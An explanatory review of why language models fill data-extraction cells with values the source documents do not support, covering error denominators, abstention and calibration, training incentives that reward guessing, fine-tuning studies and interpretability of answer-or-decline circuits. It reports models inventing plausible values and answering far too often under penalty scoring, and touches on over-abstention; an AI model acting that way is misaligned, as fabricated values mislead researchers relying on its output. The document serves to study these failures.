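# Unsupported values from language models when context is thin or unfamiliar: causes, detection and effects on data

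## What an unsupported value is and how it is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. If the text is a document followed by a question, the model will usually continue with an answer, so people now use these models for clerical work that research assistants used to do, such as extracting figures from published studies or sorting survey comments into categories. The result is a dataset, typically with one row per document and one column per question. People then use it to compute averages or fit regressions.

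An unsupported value is one that the material supplied to the model does not establish. For example, a study report may never give the mean age of its participants. That cell in the dataset should be empty, but models often fill it with a number that looks like any other in the column. The measured rate of unsupported values depends on what counts as an error and on the denominator, and published rates differ on both.

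### How a model arrives at a value

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

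A longer answer is a chain of such steps, and its probability is their product. If x is the text supplied and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This procedure produces a token at every step, because the probabilities sum to one, so it has no equivalent of leaving a cell empty. For the cell to read "not reported", those words have to be selected over "43.2" as the continuation of the text.

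The probabilities depend on the context, which is everything the user supplies with the request (documents, table rows, images, instructions), and on what the model retained from training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Even if the request includes no document, the model will put a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin", because its training text contained many books and pages about Darwin. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes this knowledge as stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which is why it is called parametric memory.

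A model's context can conflict with what it memorized in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and compared the probability of Warsaw with that of London. Across about 47,000 prompts on 218 countries, the models gave the memorized capital about 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. Rewording the question could change a single model's rate by tens of percentage points. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model "follows the document" in general, since it may do so under one phrasing and not another. The output also doesn't show where a token came from.

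### When the context settles the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. This means the context contains everything needed for a definite answer.

Their examples show how strict this standard is. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it includes the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Similarly, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the text also names Bob's mother as Alice and includes the fact that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context is sufficient because the reader can combine these facts.

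The definition does not require the answer to be true. A report with a misprinted mean age is still sufficient context for the question "what mean age does this report give?" The test is practical because one can apply it without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro classify the context in 115 hand-labeled question-context pairs as sufficient or insufficient, and it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time.

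Context that fails the test is thin. It may be missing, cut off partway or ambiguous, or it may discuss the right topic at length without giving the answer. The line between thin and sufficient context is not always clear. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes a method for judging sufficiency that did well on most of its datasets but badly on two, and attributes the failures largely to sufficiency being subjective. Suppose a report gives no mean age but lists how many participants fell into each ten-year band. One careful coder will estimate a mean from the bands and another will leave the cell blank. Instructions have to settle such cases before anyone counts errors.

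### Unsupported is not the same as false

A value can be absent from the document and still be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and defined a hallucination as any span of the summary that the article does not support. One article covered the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but still a hallucination under their definition.

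The same split runs through data extraction. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, imagine a text that mentions a famous actor by name but not the person's work, and a codebook that asks for the occupation stated or implied in the text. A coder who enters "actor" is right about the world and wrong about the task. They call such a label "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

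| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | Sound value | The document's own error, faithfully copied |
| **The context does not support it** | Recalled value | Invented value |

A recalled value is an unsupported value that is true, usually because the model retained it from training. A lucky guess also counts as recalled. An invented value is an unsupported value that is false.

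The share of unsupported values that are true varies widely between studies. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Wang and Song tested current models on short texts that carried celebrities' names, and found that 98.6% of the unsupported labels from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were true of the celebrity. The studies differ in task, subject and age of the models, so the gap between their results does not measure progress. Given this range, we can't assume that the unsupported values in a dataset are mostly wrong or mostly right.

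An unsupported value can still be true. Maynez and colleagues argued that background knowledge is welcome in summaries if it is accurate, but the case for accepting it in a dataset is weaker. A column defined as "occupation stated in the text" no longer measures that once the model fills some cells from memory, which it can do only for people who appeared in its training data. Checking a cell against the document also can't distinguish a recalled value from an invented one, since the document contains neither, so telling them apart requires another source.

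Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, use formulas to define the difference between testing an answer for support and testing it for truth. A test of support flags an answer if the reference text R fails to establish at least one of its claims c. A test of truth flags it only if some c contradicts R or is a specific, checkable claim that is false. The tests agree on a plain correct answer, on a wrong answer and on a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree on a correct answer with a *true* detail that R lacks, which only the test of support flags. In an experiment on 900 question-and-answer pairs that people had labeled for truth, most of the AI judges agreed better with the human labels when the instructions asked about truth instead of support. Truth was the target in that quiz setting. When values are supposed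 to come from a document, a check against outside records will miss any unsupported value that the model recalled correctly from memory.

The literature uses "hallucination" in several senses. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factuality. *FaithBench* (2024) does the same, so if a passage says that water has a smell, a summary calling water odorless is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) measures consistency with both the user's input and the training data, so a value faithfully recalled from training might not count as a hallucination. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies the term to content that is incorrect, contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. For anyone filling a table from documents, the useful definition is the one from 2020, which counts any unsupported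 value as a hallucination, whether or not it is true.

### What can happen to one cell

Scoring an extracted table means comparing each cell with an answer key that people have prepared from the sources. The categories go back to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations of extraction software in the early 1990s, and Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, lay them out. Leaving aside partial matches, a cell can go four ways that matter for the score:

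- **Correct value.** The source states a value and the model returns it.
- **Wrong value.** The source states a value and the model returns a different one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) has a case in which a recorded discussion put a product's target market at "15 to 35 years" and the model entered "25 to 35".
- **Missed value.** The source states a value and the model leaves the cell blank.
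- **Value where the source has none.** Chinchor and Sundheim call this "spurious".

Strictly speaking, a wrong value is also unsupported, because the document gives a different one. It is still worth counting separately, because misreading a number in the document is a different error from supplying a number the document doesn't contain.

A blank is correct when the source states no value and the model returns none. MUC-5 left correct blanks out of its metrics. Chinchor and Sundheim's reason was that an immature system leaves most cells blank because it can't fill them, and would get credit for doing so. Including the blanks would have changed the ranking of all 17 systems on an earlier test. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, credits a correct blank like any other correct answer. Both methods are defensible, but they give different scores to identical output.

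### One set of errors, three rates

Suppose 700 of 1,000 study reports state the participants' mean age and 300 do not. A model extracts all 700 ages correctly. Of the 300 cells that should be blank, it leaves 240 blank and invents an age for the other 60. The finished column therefore has 760 ages, including 60 that the reports don't support.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
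| 6% of all cells | 60 / 1,000 | How much of the whole column is wrong? |
| 20% of truly blank cells | 60 / 300 | When a report gives no age, how often does the model supply one anyway? |
| 7.9% of filled cells | 60 / 760 | Given a number in the column, how likely is it that the report never stated it? |

The 6% is the relevant rate for budgeting corrections. For averaging the column, the relevant rate is 7.9%, because an average leaves out blank cells and includes only the 760 numbers. The 20% describes the model's behavior when the evidence is missing, and it is the only one of these figures with much chance of applying to another set of documents.

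The share of invented values depends on how many values the documents lack, even when the model behaves the same way. If only 50 of the 1,000 reports lacked a mean age and the model still made up a fifth of the missing values, it would invent 10 ages, or about 1% of all cells and 1% of filled ones. If 900 lacked it, the model would invent 180, nearly two thirds of the numbers in the column. A developer who tests on well-reported studies can therefore truthfully advertise a 1% error rate without revealing how often the tool invents a value when one is missing.

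Published evaluations use all of these denominators, sometimes under names that do not show which one was chosen. The MUC-5 "overgeneration" score divides spurious values by filled cells, so it would be 7.9% here. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a "factual rate", the share of filled cells for which the answer key also has an entry, which would be 92.1%. A wrong value counts as "factual" if the key has any entry for that cell. The same column would score 94% under the rules of *ExtractBench*. AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall without documents, computes its hallucination rate over the questions a model does not answer correctly.

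### Declining, doubting and withholding

The 240 correct blanks are abstentions, where the model declines to give a value. In free text an abstention can take many forms, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts both "I don't know" and an objection to the question itself. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two rates. The abstention rate is the share of questions *requiring* abstention on which the model abstains, here 240 of 300, or 80%. The over-abstention rate is the share of *answerable* questions on which it abstains, here 0 of 700. A model that left every cell blank would have an abstention rate of 100%, but it would be useless because its over-abstention rate would also be 100%.

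Models can also attach a confidence to each value. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of values that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the values it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose the model in the example attached 92% confidence to each of its 760 numbers. Since 700 of them are correct, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence couldn't be used to find the 60 wrong ones because it would be the same for every number.

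Finding bad values requires a signal that ranks them above good ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal does this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad value looks more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad values have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good values have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The bad value has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good value, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The uniform 92% above also gives 0.5, because ties count as half. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.88 across eleven open models, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer being true as the signal.

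A ranking makes it possible to withhold the most suspect values. Coverage is the share of items for which a value is kept. In the example, coverage starts at 76%, with 760 numbers for 1,000 reports, and withholding the 160 most suspect lowers it to 60%. If those 160 include 50 of the 60 invented ages, the error rate among filled cells falls from 7.9% (60 of 760) to 1.7% (10 of 600), but 110 correct ages are also withheld. The right coverage here is 70%, because 300 of the reports don't give an age.

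Current models differ widely in coverage even before anyone sets a threshold. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions. When the correct option was listed, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%, so coverage ranged from 100% to 37%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one, which made abstaining the right response, raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Low coverage is therefore not evidence that a model is abstaining on the right questions.

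## Why training teaches models to guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and rewards so that it follows instructions and answers questions. Either stage can leave a model prone to supplying values it has no basis for. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how this happens. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that the way developers score models afterwards rewards guessing over leaving a blank. They define "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood, so their results cover invented values but not recalled ones.

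### Generating statements is harder than judging them

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, which would be an obvious cause of errors, and ask why a model would still make things up. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in the autumn.

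A model can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random passages of an error-free training text. But both strategies do poorly at matching the probabilities of the text as a whole, which is what pretraining optimizes. The argument that models must make errors is about models that match those probabilities well.

The argument compares two tasks, using a finite set of plausible statements divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The first task is to generate a statement, and the model's error rate, err, is the probability that the statement falls in E. The second is to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this second task because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement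 if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its rate of wrong judgments is called err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are usually small. The first correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The second, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

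The proof looks at the two ways to misjudge a statement:

- **The model accepts an error.** It must then generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **The model rejects a valid statement.** It has then given too little probability to something that does occur in the text. If δ is small, the total probability it gives to rejected statements is still about right. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

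The theorem therefore links invented statements to whatever makes validity hard to judge. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. A model can also make errors because it is badly suited to a task. The earlier version of the paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models processing tokens instead of letters. Birthdays cause errors for a different reason, which is that they follow no pattern a model can learn.

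### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the theorem gives a number. Suppose each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 3 states that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

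where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues summarize it with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. By an estimator dating back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the year, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. That makes the overall error rate 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%.

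The formal guarantee is weaker than "20% seen once, 20% wrong". With 364 possible wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points. The third subtracts 1.5 points at 100 million mentions, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. With only a million mentions, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, so the 20% rule is accurate only for large datasets. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model comes close to this bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million-mention example.

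In the proof, the errors fall on people who are missing from the data, not on the facts seen once. Those facts serve only to estimate how many people are missing, so the bound would hold even if a model memorized every date it saw. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why training can't help with the missing people. A date that never appears in the data can't influence training, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training finished. The model can then do no better than a coin toss at judging whether a date is right.

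Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem holds even when the text contains abstentions. If the text gives a date for 90% of questions about birthdays, a calibrated model will also give one about 90% of the time, including for people who don't appear in the text.

### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appeared in training. They call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect real conditions to produce more errors.

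The result assumes that the model is calibrated, which limits where it applies. Calibration here means only that, at one cutoff, the model's total probability for a group of statements matches how common they are in the training text. This is narrower than agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Pretraining pushes models toward this kind of calibration, because a model with a large gap between the two quantities (δ) could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such effect. Kalai and colleagues write that a model after post-training shouldn't hallucinate, and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore covers only pretrained models and sets no minimum error rate for the finished products that people use to fill in tables.

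Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They trained word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the slope expected under the simple version of the rule, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration also rose.

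They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. When they fine-tuned T5-Small, an older and very small model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times toward the end of training, false statements fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. These results support the direction of the theory, but I wouldn't use their size to predict anything about current models.

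### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers use post-training to reduce hallucination, and it could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests reward guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a blank. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than a blank whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date, and zero by answering "I don't know".

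"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favor guessing, because on its ten-point scale an unhelpful "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and an error costs L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only if

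p > t = L/(1 + L)

Giving partial credit of t for a blank and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. In the table, a blank always scores 0.

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
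| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The right penalty depends on how the data will be used. A penalty of L = 9 suits a dataset in which one wrong value does as much harm as nine correct values do good.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −0.05 against −0.56. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Some of its lower accuracy had come from declining questions it could have answered correctly.

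### Four frontier models with the penalty stated

Kalai and colleagues call a test "open rubric" if the question includes the scoring rule. In February 2026 they used SimpleQA to see whether such tests would encourage developers to adopt a consistency check that reduces errors. In this check, a model answers a question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If they agree, it returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know".

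For each model, the table shows the score without the check before the arrow and the score with the check after it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
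| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. But the check also removes many errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, falls from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Once the questions state the rule, the check improves every score. At L = 0, where abstaining can't help, the check instead has the model pick the better of its two answers.

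Kalai and colleagues also tried L = 3 and L = 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by leaving the test blank. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model chose to give were correct, even though answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models answered far too often, although Kalai and colleagues report that they abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, in all cases but one.

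Mistakes in the test can't explain this. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. A perfect model marked wrong on those questions would still score 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 at the highest penalty.

The experiment shows which scoring rules would favor a cautious method. It involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on open-rubric tests would become more reliable.

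### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Two 2024 studies provide more direct evidence about training. Both used fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples.

A model can't easily learn the right answer to a training question about something unfamiliar, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted that the model would give the same kind of answer to any new question on an unfamiliar subject.

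Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For the unfamiliar questions, half of the training answers were B and half were C. On new questions, the model usually chose the right letter if the subject was familiar, but its answers approached an even split between B and C as subjects became less familiar. With trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, the model's abstentions were unrelated to familiarity.

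Kang and colleagues also trained models with rewards, which tests the incentive argument directly. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often if abstaining also scored −3, but abstained more often if it scored 0. Both results fit the scoring, since a random pick among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

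In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts damages its use of old ones. They counted a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S never produced it across many attempts, and then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after long training.

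Relabeling the unknown facts as "I don't know" prevented most of the decline. With a half-and-half mixture, the model trained with relabeling answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the best model trained without relabeling. Here too, a developer who measured only accuracy would choose the model that made more than twice as many errors.

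Gekhman and colleagues suspected that their model had learned a habit of answering without a basis, because the damage spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer Qwen and Llama models and also saw accuracy on old facts drop, by about 15 percentage points. They then taught models invented facts. After learning that a made-up city, "Bergadena", is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of answering should have done the same harm in both cases, so the main cause seems instead to be that new facts overwrite similar old ones. A training method that keeps the model's outputs close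 to those of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts that the model used to get right, so their revision doesn't affect Kang and colleagues' finding, which is about questions the model could never answer. The relabeling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues fits that finding well. For people who fine-tune a model to extract data, the finding means that if human coders filled some training cells from their own knowledge when the document gave no value, the model will probably learn to fill such cells too.

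### Objections to the incentive account

The proposed link between benchmarks and guessing is indirect: developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The indirect link is plausible, and the reward experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that scoring can produce guessing when used in training. But there is no comparable experiment on how companies train their commercial models. GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy.

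The theorem's bound applies only to calibrated pretrained models, so it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. As OpenAI points out, a model can always abstain. Greater accuracy or web search would help with birthdays that someone has published, but not with answers that nobody recorded, such as the mean age of a study's participants when the report never gives it.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, rather than taking the simpler step of adding more hallucination tests. Such tests already exist, and they argue that these have little influence compared with the many accuracy scores that developers compete on. They acknowledge that their proposal is weakened because ordinary users rarely state a penalty for errors. People who extract data can state one in their instructions, but the negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 suggest that this alone will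 not be enough.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework behind the singleton result defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2026 version avoids this by letting E be any set of errors, but its main example is still a question that the model has to answer from memory.

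I think the theorem is less discouraging for extraction from documents. If a report gives no mean age, "not reported" is a valid answer, and a reader can usually confirm that from the report. A model can learn to make this judgment, though it can't learn a birthday missing from its training data. When err_iiv is low, the bound no longer forces a high error rate, so unsupported values in extracted tables probably come more from post-training than from any statistical limit.

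## How a model decides to answer or to decline

Post-training can teach a model to decline, but the model still has to tell which questions to answer and which to decline. Researchers have traced parts of this process through the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The activations often contain some sign that an answer is missing, even when the model gives one anyway.

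### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested whether a model detects that a name is unfamiliar. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

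Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many concepts. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalizes the number of directions in each sum, so a single direction often comes to represent one recognizable concept. For every direction, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, and then did the reverse subtraction. They ranked the directions by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that the top-ranked ones would work for films as well as for players.

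The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple α of a direction d to the activations x:

x_new = x + αd

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without steering, and nearly all of them when the researchers added the "unknown" direction to its activations. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer write to that direction, it declined far fewer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The interventions were strong, about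 twice the normal size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The directions also affect recall. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of them copy facts from the position of the name. These heads attend more strongly to known names, and adding the "unknown" direction weakened this attention even when the name was familiar.

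Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before post-training, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal to declining. This would explain how the model in Kang and colleagues' experiment could answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions it had never seen.

### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a circuit that is active for any question leads it to reply that it has too little information. A feature for known entities can suppress this circuit, so Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When researchers artificially activated the "known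 answer" features, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

The known-entity feature can also wrongly switch off the default refusal without any intervention. This may happen when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. For example, if a researcher is filling in birth years for a list of scientists, a name that appears on hundreds of papers may be familiar to the model even if no text in its training data gave the birth year. A completely obscure name could be safer because nothing would suppress the refusal. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment can't test this because they discarded the partly known names.

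Both studies tested recall of facts from memory. In data extraction, the decision to answer should depend on whether the document gives the value. If the known-entity signal also suppresses refusals in that setting, it would encourage recalled values like those in Wang and Song's experiment with celebrities. Neither study tested this with documents. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

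### Measuring the choice before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions about documents as well as questions from memory. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, and 1,000 items from each of three tests:

- **KUQ** has questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved research problems.
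- **SQuAD 2.0** pairs passages with questions, some of which sound plausible but have no answer in the passage.
- **MuSiQue** has questions that require combining several documents. In the unanswerable versions, one of the necessary documents is missing.

A model's token probabilities come from raw scores called logits, which Nguyen and colleagues read just before the first token of the response. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is the score of the best answering token, c*, minus the score of the best declining token, a*:

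Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

A margin of 3 means that the best answering token is about 20 times as probable as the best declining token, since e³ ≈ 20. A margin of zero or more counts as a decision to answer. This rule matched what the model did in its full response 97.6% of the time, and most of the exceptions were responses that began with an answer and then reversed. The list of declining tokens doesn't include "null" or the "Not" of "not reported", which are common ways to mark a blank in an extracted table, so the results apply most directly to answers in prose.

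The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and test, and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. But the margin still favored answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. This rate was 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41% for the smallest Gemma. By test, it was highest on SQuAD 2.0, at 39%, and lowest on MuSiQue, at 10%. However, the models also declined 42% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, so their low rate there is largely due to a general tendency to decline.

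### Tracing the margin to components

Each layer of these models contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the information at a single position. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the token scores. The margin therefore splits into one contribution per component:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

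Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ collects the terms that don't come from any component. A positive contribution favors answering and a negative one favors declining. The split treats a final rescaling step as fixed.

In one example, the smallest Llama model answered yes when asked whether data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The margin in favor of answering was +7.94. A single MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27, and everything else added up to −0.33, slightly in favor of declining. KUQ labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but many readers would accept a "yes", so some of the errors on this test are debatable.

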